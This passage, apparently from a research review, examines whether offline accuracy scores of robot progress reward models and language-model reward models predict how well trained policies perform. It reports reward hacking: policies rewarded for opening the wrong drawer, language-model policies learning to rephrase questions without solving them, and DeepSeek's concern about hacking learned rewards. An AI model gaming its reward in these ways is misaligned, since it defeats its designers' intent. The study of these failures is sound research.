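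Rocamonde and colleagues tested the effect of domain shift, the difference between the images a model trained on and those it has to score. With the simulator's original graphics, the humanoid knelt successfully in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours and textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%. In a task where a car must climb a mountain, the original CLIP reward was highest near the right place but rose unevenly on the way there, and agents failed to learn. With textures added to the car and the mountain, agents succeeded every time under most settings of the reward. Domain shift may also explain part of the failure in Minigrid, whose coloured shapes look nothing like the photographs CLIP was trained on.

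## Whether test scores of robot reward models predict the trained robot

In the last two years, several groups have trained vision-language models to judge how far a robot has got with its task, which CLIP was not trained to do. Such a model takes a video and an instruction and returns its estimate as a progress reward. Designers usually publish each model with its score on recorded videos, and someone choosing between models will probably look at that score first.

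In their survey of these models, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish progress fidelity, which is how closely a model's output follows the real state of the task, from downstream utility, which is how much the output helps a robot that learns from it or acts on it. They warn that a reward may improve a policy without representing progress faithfully, and that an accurate estimate of progress may still be unsuitable for controlling a robot as it acts.

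### What value-order correlation measures

A common offline score is value-order correlation (VOC), the correlation between a model's predicted progress and the time of each frame in videos of successful attempts. A VOC of 1 means the two rise together, and 0 means they are unrelated. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses rank correlation, so only the order of the scores matters. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses Pearson correlation, which also favours an even rise. If four evenly spaced frames score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the rank correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is about 0.90.

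In a successful video, progress and time rise together, so a model can get a perfect VOC by counting frames. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) included a frame counter in a comparison of 27 evaluators. Its VOC was 1.000, higher than that of any real model. VOC also uses only videos paired with the correct instruction, so a model can ignore the instruction without lowering its score. The smoothness of embedding curves shares this weakness, since it also describes only successful attempts.

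Training can push a model towards these shortcuts. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues' Robometer learns from demonstrations in which frame t of T is labelled t/T, so its VOC on successful videos mostly measures how well it reproduces these time-based labels. *RynnValue* (2026) describes another shortcut, in which a model that processes several frames extrapolates from its own earlier predictions. This produces a smooth curve that doesn't respond when the robot fails.

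*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) points out that VOC also penalises a model for correctly lowering its score during a mistake in the task, because the measure is based on the assumption that progress only rises.

Liu and colleagues propose a test for each blind spot. In the first, they play a successful video forwards and then backwards, measure how well the model's scores agree with true progress in each half, and average the two results. A model whose score simply rises with time gets 1 for the first half and −1 for the second, so its average is 0. In the second test, they keep the video the same and change the object, action, placement or constraint in the instruction. The model passes only if its score rises more under the true instruction than under every altered one.

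### Error and ranking on failed attempts

Other offline scores use failed attempts. Mean absolute error is the average gap between the predicted progress and a label. Kendall's τ measures how well the model ranks attempts of different quality. It is the number of pairs the model orders correctly minus the number it orders wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs.

The table shows how these test scores can disagree. Three imaginary models give final scores to a failed, a half-finished and a successful attempt, whose true progress is 0, 0.5 and 1. Each model's score rises steadily during the video of the successful attempt, so each has a VOC of 1.

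| Model | Failed | Half-finished | Successful | Average error | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Scores everything at half its true value | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Overrates the half-finished attempt | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The third model has the lowest error, but a robot trained to maximise its final score would stop halfway. With the second model, the robot would still learn to finish, despite the larger error.

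Real models show similar disagreements. Liang, Lin and colleagues marked the moments when progress was lost in 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies. The last column combines precision and recall in detecting those losses, with 1 being a perfect score.

| Evaluator | VOC | Kendall's τ | Detecting lost progress (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
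| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| RynnValue-4B | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.235 |

RoboReward-4B has one of the higher VOCs among the models built for robots, but the lowest score for detecting lost progress. It outputs only five grades, which are too coarse to register most changes. It is still useful for sorting finished attempts. The 10% it rated highest contained about twice the share of full successes found in a random selection. VLAC-Cut detects lost progress better than the other specialised models in the table, but in two of the harder tests it gave half of the failed attempts a score typical of success.

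Models noticed dropped objects more easily than misplaced ones, because a misplaced object looks like progress unless the model checks its position against the instruction. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) also finds that three leading models overrate unsafe or careless behaviour that people would mark down, and attributes this to a shortage of failures in the training data.

Liang, Lin and colleagues argue that how accurate a reward model must be depends on its use. To choose among finished attempts, it only has to rank them correctly. Training a policy requires a more accurate model, because the policy will tend to find cases where the score doesn't match performance on the task. They trained no policies, however, so their argument rests on recordings.

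### RoboReward

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that offline accuracy predicts training success. It used three simulated manipulation tasks from the Robomimic benchmark and started with a diffusion policy that had already learned from demonstrations. A diffusion policy produces actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. An algorithm called DSRL then improved the policy by learning which noise to start from.

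Lee and colleagues labelled simulated episodes in three ways and fine-tuned an open vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, to predict each kind of label from a video of the whole episode. The binary label was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The continuous label was the simulator's measure of progress, from 0 to 1, and the discrete label was that progress sorted into five grades. Averaged over three runs, policies trained on the learned continuous or discrete reward did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's exact success signal, while policies trained on the learned binary reward did clearly worse.

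The exact signal was also binary, so a correct binary reward was good enough for these tasks, and the difficulty came from learning one. One possible reason is that misjudging a near miss by one grade on a five-grade scale changes the reward by a quarter of its range, while misjudging a binary label changes it by the whole range.

Lee and colleagues then tested several training checkpoints of the discrete-progress model and the original Qwen2.5-VL. They measured each model's average error on held-out episodes and used each model to train policies until the policies converged. Accuracy and policy performance had a correlation of 0.83, so accuracy accounts for about 69% of the variation in performance.

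The correlation is strong, but the policies received their reward only once, at the end of each episode, so the experiment compares graded feedback with all-or-nothing feedback and doesn't test rewards given at every step. The reward models were also earlier and later versions of a single model. An early version is probably worse than a late one in most respects, perhaps including reward variance, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of accuracy. It also doesn't show that average error would correctly rank models with different designs.

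Lee and colleagues built RoboRewardBench, a set of 2,831 robot videos with human-checked grades from 1 to 5, and tested 22 vision-language models on it. Their own RoboReward 8B had the lowest average error, at 0.665 grades. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model specialised for robotics, came eleventh with 0.906. They then used both models, and a person's verdict of success or failure, to train a real robot arm on two tasks that neither model had been tuned for. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

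| Reward | Move toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human verdict | 75% | 90% |

The model with the lower error led to the better policy on both tasks. But the experiment covered just two of the 22 models, so it confirms only the benchmark's ranking of those two.

A reward model's average error on a benchmark can also differ greatly from its error on a particular robot. RoboReward 8B's error was 1.394 on videos of one two-armed robot, about twice its overall average. Benchmark results also depend on how the testers obtain failures. Lee and colleagues created many of their failure examples by cutting successful videos short or pairing them with altered instructions. When they trained the smaller 4B model without such examples, its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450,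 but its error on the part of the benchmark that comes from real policy evaluations fell slightly, from 0.806 to 0.797.

### Robometer

Robometer scores every frame and estimates whether the task is complete. Its training data includes over a million recordings. It learns from the t/T progress labels and also learns to pick the better of two attempts, so it can use failed attempts that have no progress labels.

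Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested Robometer on 976 new videos that none of the compared models had trained on. The videos show six embodiments (different kinds of robots, and human hands), three of which were new to Robometer. Robometer had a VOC of 0.94 and a Kendall's τ of 0.64, compared with 0.88 and 0.50 for RoboReward-4B. In another of their tests, the two measures favored different models. After fine-tuning on a dataset of robot failures, Qwen3-VL had a higher VOC than an unadapted Robometer (0.727 against 0.652) but was much worse at ranking attempts, with a Kendall's τ of 0.102 against 0.436.

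They also trained three versions of Robometer on data from LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark, and scored them on LIBERO tasks left out of the training data.

| Training data for the reward model | VOC | Kendall's τ | Average lead of successes over failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Progress labels and comparisons | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| The same, plus failed attempts | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

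Adding comparisons lowered VOC but improved the ranking. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues then trained policies from scratch on two of the unseen tasks. Policies learned fastest with the third version, which was two to four times as sample-efficient as a sparse reward. That version has the best score in every column, so we can't tell from this result which score predicts learning. They also chose tasks that a policy can eventually learn almost perfectly from a sparse reward, so the experiment tests learning speed rather than final performance.

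In real-robot experiments with DSRL and π0, a general-purpose robot policy, training on Robometer's rewards raised the success rate from 20% to 85% on a single-stage task. Training on RoboReward-4B's rewards reached 55%. On a two-stage task, the success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. This order matches the offline scores, but the two models differ in more than accuracy. RoboReward was designed to grade finished episodes, but here it also had to provide intermediate rewards and decide when the task was complete. It often gave its top grade when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake.

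In another experiment, a robot learned two tasks from a fixed set of recordings of expert and poor attempts. Its success rate was on average 2.4 times as high with Robometer as with the best alternative. RoboReward's grades worked about as well as a sparse reward. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they may overstate performance at the end of training.

### DenseReward

The cup-stacking and ball experiments in *DenseReward* compared a robot trained with the paper's learned reward to one trained without it. In its simulated experiments on LIBERO, adding the learned reward to the success signal gave similar or better success rates. None of these experiments included a rival reward model, so they can't show whether a better offline score leads to a better policy.

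*DenseReward* does compare several models in a simpler test of control. At each step, the simulator tries 28 small movements, the reward model scores the results, and the robot makes the highest-scoring movement. The last column below shows how close the gripper came to the target object, averaged over three objects. Lower is better in both columns.

| Reward model | Average error, on a scale of 0 to 1 | Closest distance to object |
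|---|---|---|
| DenseReward | 0.081 | 0.229 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.230 | 0.300 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.275 | 0.267 |
| Robometer | 0.366 | Not tested |

The two measures agree on the best model but rank the two versions of RoboReward in opposite orders. With a can as the target, RoboReward-4B came closer than DenseReward (0.199 against 0.219), although its average error was more than three times as large. Reaching an object is also only the start of most manipulation tasks, so this test is weak evidence of which model would train the best policy.

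Robometer has the largest error here, although it led in its own designers' tests, which measured something different. *DenseReward* labels every frame by its own rules: the score rises until a collision, missed grasp or drop, then decays. A model that follows another convention has a large error even if it ranks attempts well. The DenseReward model was also trained on data from the same sources as the test set, which gives it a further advantage.

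The average error over all frames may also fail to reflect the errors that matter most. On the real arm, each short sequence of actions earned −1 plus the model's score, so waiting in a state scored 0.95 earned −0.05 per sequence, compared with −0.5 in a state scored 0.5. If the model overrates a near miss, the robot gains little reward by correcting it, but a few such frames barely change the average error.

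### Comparisons between several reward models

No published study appears to have trained robots on a large set of reward models and compared the results with the models' offline scores. Liang, Lin and colleagues and Liu and colleagues scored many models, but only on recordings. The studies that trained robots compared only a few reward models.

*Grana* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It used several reward models to score the same recorded attempts at two tasks, inserting a star-shaped part and moving tubes from a box to a rack, then trained a policy on each model's scores with offline reinforcement learning. Four of the models were also tested on 50 held-out tasks, and those with lower error there produced policies with equal or higher success rates on both trained tasks. Policies trained on Grana's own rewards succeeded 65.0% and 66.7% of the time, compared with 50.0% and 41.7% for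 the best alternatives.

This supports the use of average error, but four models are too few to establish a general relationship. Four models would match a particular order by chance one time in 24, and more often if ties are allowed. A correlation across four models must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, compared with about 0.44 across 20 models. This is also weaker evidence about training by trial and error, because the policies learned from fixed recordings, as in VIP's real-robot tests.

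Results can also vary by task for a single reward model. In *Large Reward Models* (2026), Qwen3-VL scored 60 recorded attempts at each of four tasks, and the robot then learned to imitate the attempts, with more weight on those that scored higher. Success rose on putting a toy giraffe in a bowl and taking a tissue out of a box. It fell by 11.6 percentage points on placing a can on a cube and by 28.4 points on opening a drawer, so a single overall score for Qwen3-VL could not have predicted both the gains and the losses.

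The designers of the winning model ran most of these comparisons. *Dream2Reward* (2026), for example, labelled recordings of four real-robot tasks with Robometer, Robo-Dopamine and its own model, and its own model led to the highest success rate on every task. RoboReward, Robometer and Grana also did best in the papers that introduced them. Designers choose the tasks, the labels and the competing models, so agreement between their offline scores and their training results is weaker evidence than it would be in an independent comparison.

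### Testing the reward on the robot's own attempts

Luo, Xu and colleagues (*CriticHack*, 2026) tested Robometer independently and found a failure that ordinary offline scores can miss. They trained diffusion policies to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and counted how often the policies opened the upper drawer instead. They then ran the policies on a real arm without further training.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
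|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's exact signal | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training with Robometer raised both the success rate and the number of wrong-drawer attempts, so the success rate alone would have shown only an improvement. Robometer's accuracy on the starting policy's attempts also looked good, because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But it scored a success above a wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time. The average was high because most failures were attempts that achieved little, and Robometer scored successes above those about 91% of the time.

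Whether training makes an outcome more common depends on which other outcomes it competes with. For a policy that maximises reward with a KL penalty, Luo and colleagues show that a small amount of optimisation makes an outcome more common if its average reward exceeds the average for the attempts it competes with. On the drawer task, Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, against an average of 0.32 over all attempts. Successes and wrong-drawer attempts therefore both replaced low-scoring failures, even though successes scored highest.

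A designer can therefore test a reward model before training by letting the starting policy make a few hundred attempts, labeling the outcomes, and checking whether any unwanted outcome scores higher than the attempts it would replace. This test predicted the result correctly in all nine of the main training studies, and Luo and colleagues made seven of those predictions in advance. In a cube-stacking task, they predicted that Robometer would encourage stacking the wrong cube in one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

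In a set of drawer experiments with a more restricted policy, the change in how often wrong-drawer attempts occurred correlated at 0.80 with how far their scores exceeded the average. It correlated at only 0.10 with how accurately the reward separated successes from wrong-drawer attempts.

The test also led to the fix in the table's last row. After each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues returned every object not named in the instruction to its original position, re-rendered the images and had Robometer score them. Opening the wrong drawer then earned little reward.

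The test needed 120 to 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 episodes for one training run. It has so far covered two tasks. The designer must know which unwanted outcomes to label, and the test can't detect behaviour that first appears during training.

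## Reward accuracy and stepwise rewards in language model training

RoboReward found a correlation of 0.83 between reward accuracy and policy performance across successive versions of one reward model. Language models have more than a hundred reward models with different designs and training data, so researchers can test whether accuracy predicts policy performance across designs. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the final answer, which provides a sparse but nearly exact reward. Researchers can test whether feedback on parts of an answer improves on that reward.

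### Benchmark scores and trained models

Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with each of 13 reward models. They chose reward models with a wide range of benchmark scores and ran each combination three times. Like Razin and colleagues, they used ArmoRM as the ground truth. For each language model, the rank correlation between the reward models' ranking accuracy and the increase in ground truth reward they produced was below 0.4, and it was sometimes negative.

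With 13 reward models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level, and a measured correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.7. Accuracy would have been a poor way to choose among these 13 models, but the experiment is too small to show that accuracy is irrelevant. The results were similar with other prompts, with a different ground truth model and with a GPT model judging the finished policies.

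Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, ran a similar test with a new accuracy benchmark, where most prompts require a reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four. They used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, with PPO. Before training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very weak reward models tended to produce worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies with about the same average, near the 60.3 of a Tulu model trained directly on preferences. For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint from several training configurations, which may have hidden some differences between the policies.

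That pattern held only when the reward model and the policy had similar training histories. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct often scored higher on the benchmark but were much worse for training the Tulu policy, although both descend from the same Llama base model. The policy's performance also dropped when the reward model's training prompts came from a different source than its own. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model.

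Other results also count against choosing a reward model by its benchmark score. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse language models after training. Shang and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive of the trained policy's quality than its accuracy on the prompts used to train the policy.

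Accuracy predicts performance when the reward model only selects answers. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-n. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the selected answers' average performance on seven tests. *RM-Bench* (2024) also found that reward models with higher accuracy on its benchmark gave larger best-of-n gains in mathematics and programming.

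Low reward variance doesn't weaken best-of-n selection, which also keeps answers close to what the starting policy would produce. With 16 samples, selection can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as before, whereas reinforcement learning can make a very rare answer the usual one.

### Errors that help and errors that harm

Shang and colleagues attribute the weak correlation partly to ranking accuracy counting all errors equally. In the simple softmax policy they analyse, an output's score rises with both its probability and how far its reward exceeds the average, so a common output can gain probability quickly even if a rarer one has a higher reward.

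Suppose the optimal output is worth 1, a mediocre output is worth 0.8, and every other output is worth −1. The table gives the starting probabilities, with the remaining 79% spread over many bad outputs, and shows how fast each score rises at first.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Rise when trained on the true reward | Rise when the mediocre output gets −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
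| Optimal | 1% | 1 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 20% | 0.8 | 0.284 | −0.004 |

Under the true reward, the mediocre output's score rises about 18 times as fast as the optimal one's, so the policy moves towards the mediocre output. As the average reward approaches 0.8, the optimal output's lead over the average shrinks from 1.62 towards 0.2, and the optimal output also becomes rarer. If the designer wrongly gives the mediocre output a reward of −1, only the optimal output's score rises.

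Shang and colleagues ran this case with several starting probabilities. With the true reward, the policy concentrated on the mediocre output and stalled, while the wrong reward moved it straight to the optimal output. This stall lasted longer when the optimal output was rarer at the start.

The delay provably has no upper limit. If p is the optimal output's starting probability, training takes at least on the order of p^(−14/13) with the true reward and at most on the order of 1/p with the wrong one. These rates are close, so making the optimal output a million times rarer raises their ratio only about threefold. The theorem therefore guarantees a long delay in absolute terms, but the experiments are better evidence that the delay can be large relative to total training time.

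A reward error that helps when training is long can hurt when training is short. In the table's example, the average true reward initially rises at a rate of about 0.081 when the policy is trained on the true reward, but falls at about 0.001 when it is trained on the wrong one. If training stopped early, the policy trained on the true reward would be better, because it would at least have learned to produce the mediocre output.

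Reward errors on very improbable outputs do little damage in a short training run, and some errors on common outputs do little damage too. If an output's reward is wrong but still below the policy's current average reward, the output generally doesn't gain probability, which is harmless unless it was the best output.

The most familiar harmful error is to score a bad output above the best one, which leads to reward hacking. Shang and colleagues identify another. Suppose the 20% output is worth −1 but the reward model gives it 0.8. The policy stalls on this bad output, even though the reward model still scores the optimal output highest. A benchmark that only checks whether the best answer beats the others would give a perfect score to both this model and the one that helped training by scoring a mediocre output at −1.

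The theorem treats outputs as unrelated, but a neural network's update for one output also changes similar ones. Shang and colleagues show that if the mediocre and optimal outputs have similar features, learning the first doesn't necessarily hinder learning the second. If their features point in opposing directions, the delay is longer and the policy may never reach the optimal output.

### Accuracy that leaves out harmless errors

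Shang and colleagues used the theory to define harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every worse answer scores below the average reward of the policy's own answers. Suppose that average is 0.5, and the reward model gives a good answer 0.2 and a bad one 0.3. This is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because neither answer would be likely to gain probability. If the bad answer scored 0.6, the ranking would be an error under both measures.

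Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated better than ordinary accuracy with the increase in ground truth reward. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually lost less of the best available improvement than choosing by ordinary accuracy. But the correlations for harm-aware accuracy also stayed below 0.4. A further version that gave less weight to answers the policy was unlikely to produce did not help consistently.

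The measure can rate a flawed reward too highly. In the example above, the good answer might be the best available, and a reward of 0.2 would discourage it. The designer can't tell from preference labels whether this has happened, because they show which answer is better but not how good either one is. Shang and colleagues suggest that this may limit any measure that uses only rankings.

### Partial credit

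The same theory applies when a designer can check the parts of a task exactly. Shang and colleagues added two instructions to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb. All prompts in a dataset had the same two instructions, which came from IFBench, a benchmark for following precise instructions. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only if the answer followed both.

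When one of the two instructions was much easier at the start, the policy trained with partial credit sometimes learned only that one, while the policy trained with the all-or-nothing reward learned both. Both rewards tended to work well when the instructions were about equally easy.

Suppose a policy follows the easy instruction 60% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time, independently. It follows only the easy one in 58.8% of its answers and both in 1.2%. With partial credit, the average reward is 0.31, and in the simple softmax model the score for following only the easy instruction rises about 13 times as fast as the score for following both. With the all-or-nothing reward, only the score for following both rises.

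A policy can learn from an all-or-nothing reward only if some of its answers succeed. At a 1.2% success rate, a group of 16 answers has about an 18% chance of containing at least one success. If none succeed, all the answers get the same reward, which gives GRPO no differences to train on. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the starting policy almost never succeeded. In that work, training with partial credit before switching to an all-or-nothing reward worked better than using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

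Starting probabilities alone don't determine whether partial credit helps. In some experiments with one much easier instruction, the policy learned both instructions quickly with partial credit but failed with the all-or-nothing reward. This may be because practising the easy instruction sometimes makes the hard one easier to learn, an effect the simple softmax model leaves out.

### How designers train process reward models

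A process reward model scores each step of a written solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the finished answer. Designers first trained process reward models on labels from people who read solutions and marked each step as right or wrong. Human labeling is expensive, so later methods estimate the labels automatically. They take a solution up to a given step, have a language model complete it many times, and record how often the final answer is correct. If 12 of 20 completions succeed, the step's label is 0.6.

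These completions multiply the amount of text the language model has to generate. They also require restarting from any intermediate point, which is easy with text. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that this requirement rules out such methods for robots, which can't return to an arbitrary state.

Using a process reward also requires choosing how to combine the step scores. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that adding them up lets a policy exploit steps that the reward model wrongly scores highly. A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 totals 1.9, and adding two useless steps that each score 0.9 raises the total to 3.7. The PURE method instead uses the lowest score, which stays at 0.1 however many such steps the policy adds.

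### Progress under a separate prover

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) note in *Rewarding Progress* that automatically labelled process rewards had until then improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2% in reinforcement learning. They argue that the usual label, the chance of success after a step, is the wrong measure because it also reflects how good the earlier steps were. A step that lowers the chance of success from 60% to 55% gets a label of 0.55, while one that raises it from 20% to 40% gets only 0.40. They instead reward the change, which is −0.05 for the first step and +0.20 for the second.

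They also argue that the chance of success should not be that of the policy in training. A policy gradient algorithm already reinforces a step according to how much it improves the policy's own chance of success. Adding the same quantity as a reward only makes the update larger. They therefore measure progress by a separate prover policy, which takes over after each step and tries to finish the solution. Each step is worth

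Q(s, a) + αA′(s, a),

where Q is the policy's own chance of success after the step, A′ is the change in the prover's chance, and α is a weight.

This resembles potential shaping, with the prover's chance of success as the potential. Over a whole solution, the changes in that chance add up to the final result minus the prover's chance at the start. If the algorithm also credited each step with all the later changes, the added reward would only rescale the outcome reward. Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own change, so the prover changes the direction of the update, and Ng and colleagues' guarantee no longer applies. For example, if a step raises the prover's chance by 0.4 but lowers the policy's own by 0.1, because the policy can't yet carry out the approach it has begun, the update with α = 1 still encourages the step.

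The prover must therefore suit the policy. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the policy improves per update. The bound rises when the prover's scores vary more across the policy's steps, and falls when they conflict with the policy's own scores. A very weak prover fails whichever step it continues from, and a very strong one succeeds, so neither distinguishes good steps from bad ones. When Setlur and colleagues used a strong prover's chance of success itself as the reward, policies learned to rephrase the question without solving it.

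A best-of-K prover makes K attempts with the policy and succeeds if at least one is correct. Whether it enlarges or shrinks the difference a step makes depends on how often the policy already succeeds. If a step raises the policy's chance of success from 5% to 10%, a best-of-4 prover's chance rises from 19% to 34%, an increase about three times as large. The prover's chance rises only from 97% to 99% when a step raises the policy's from 60% to 70%.

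Setlur and colleagues trained reward models to predict a prover's progress and used them to train Gemma 2B and 9B on competition mathematics. Accuracy rose by 11% for the 2B policy and 15% for the 9B policy, in both cases over 7% more than with outcome rewards alone. The policies also reached the accuracy of outcome-trained policies about six times as fast. The best prover for both was the original 2B model, though it was weaker than either policy. The reward model stayed fixed throughout training and remained useful after the policies had overtaken the prover.

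The sixfold figure includes only reinforcement learning iterations, not the many completions needed beforehand to train the reward model. The gain in accuracy is more important for final performance. Setlur and colleagues attribute the gain to exploration, because a promising first step can earn reward even if the rest of the solution fails. When they drew 64 or more answers per problem, the policy trained on outcome rewards solved fewer problems than the model before reinforcement learning. The policy trained on progress solved more problems than the outcome-trained policy at every number of answers they tested.

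### Why DeepSeek-R1 used rules instead

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained the reasoning model R1-Zero without process rewards, using GRPO and rules that checked the final answer and its format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek used no learned outcome or step reward model for reasoning tasks because it had observed reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining the reward model would take computing power and complicate the process.

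The first version of the paper listed process reward models among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts. According to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, and concluded that a learned process reward inevitably leads to reward hacking.

R1's results show that a sparse reward can be enough to train a strong reasoning model, given a capable starting model and 10,400 training steps, but not how a process reward would have compared under the same conditions. DeepSeek's experience with helpfulness, which rules can't check, supports its concern about reward hacking. It added preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because training on them for longer could lead to hacking.

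### Implicit process rewards

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, tried to overcome these obstacles with a method called PRIME. It builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which showed how to obtain step scores from a model trained only on final results. The reward model is itself a language model, and its reward for token t is

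r(yₜ) = β log [π_φ(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ)],

where π_φ is the probability the reward model gives the token after the preceding text, π_ref is the probability under a reference model, and β is 0.05. Training adjusts π_φ so that the sum over all tokens predicts whether the answer is correct. For example, log ratios that add up to 44 give a total reward of 2.2, which stands for a 90% chance of being correct. A token that π_φ makes twice as likely as the reference does contributes about 0.035.

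PRIME needs only a correct-or-incorrect label for each answer to train the reward model, so it can update the model on the policy's latest answers throughout training. But the labels constrain only the total reward for each answer, so there is no direct check that the right tokens get the credit.

Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with the same algorithm using only the exact outcome reward. Both runs started from a 7-billion-parameter model trained with supervised fine-tuning. The scores are averages over seven mathematics and programming benchmarks.

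| Training steps | Outcome reward only | PRIME (outcome and token rewards) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| 80 | – | 36.8 |
| 160 | – | 36.5 |
| 240 | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| 320 | – | 41.7 |
| 592 | – | 43.9 |

PRIME reached the outcome-only run's final training reward in 40% of the steps. At step 240, it led by 4.1 points on the benchmarks. The outcome-only run stopped there, so the comparison can't show whether that run would have caught up. Each PRIME step also takes more computation because PRIME runs and updates a reward model.

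PRIME's comparison of two reward models bears more directly on whether offline accuracy matters. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model in advance on 500,000 additional answers from other language models. They started the other as a copy of the initial policy, so at first it gave every token a reward of zero and could not judge answers. The second reward model led to a much better policy. Cui and colleagues suggest this is because it learned only from the policy's own answers, an explanation that fits the effect of shared origins in *RewardBench 2*.

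When Cui and colleagues froze the pretrained reward model, its accuracy on the policy's answers started high but fell as the policy changed, which is what the overoptimisation curves would suggest. Reward models that kept training became more accurate. But greater accuracy didn't always help. When they updated the reward model just before scoring each batch, its accuracy rose but the policy's training reward stayed about the same.

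### Token rewards from supervised fine-tuning

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, obtained a dense reward without any judgement of right or wrong. They started with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model to reproduce example responses. They prove that this is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain the examples. Under that reward r, the fine-tuned model's probability for token a in context s satisfies

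log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s),

where s′ is the context with the new token added and V is the value of a context. The last two terms are potential shaping without discounting, so the log probability has the same best policy as r.

Log probabilities are never positive, so a policy can raise their total by writing shorter responses. Li and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the log probability that a checkpoint from halfway through fine-tuning assigns to the same token. The reward is then positive for tokens that became more likely in the second half of fine-tuning. In a worked wage calculation, they changed an overtime multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2, and the wrong digit received a low reward.

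They fine-tuned four models on 100,000 examples, then trained them further with this reward, given either at each token or as a single total at the end of the response. GPT-4o compared each model's responses with those it gave before the further training. The table shows win rates averaged over three instruction-following benchmarks, where 50% means no improvement.

| Model | Total given at the end | Reward given at each token |
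|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 61.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.8% | 57.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.9% | 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.7% | 64.1% |

This experiment isolates reward timing unusually well because both versions give any response the same total reward. In the token-by-token version, each token gets credit only for rewards from that point on, since it can't affect earlier ones. For a basic policy gradient, this removes noise without changing the average update. Three of the four models gained only 1 to 3 percentage points. Mistral gained 12, so noise may have kept its training on the end-of-response reward from working at all.

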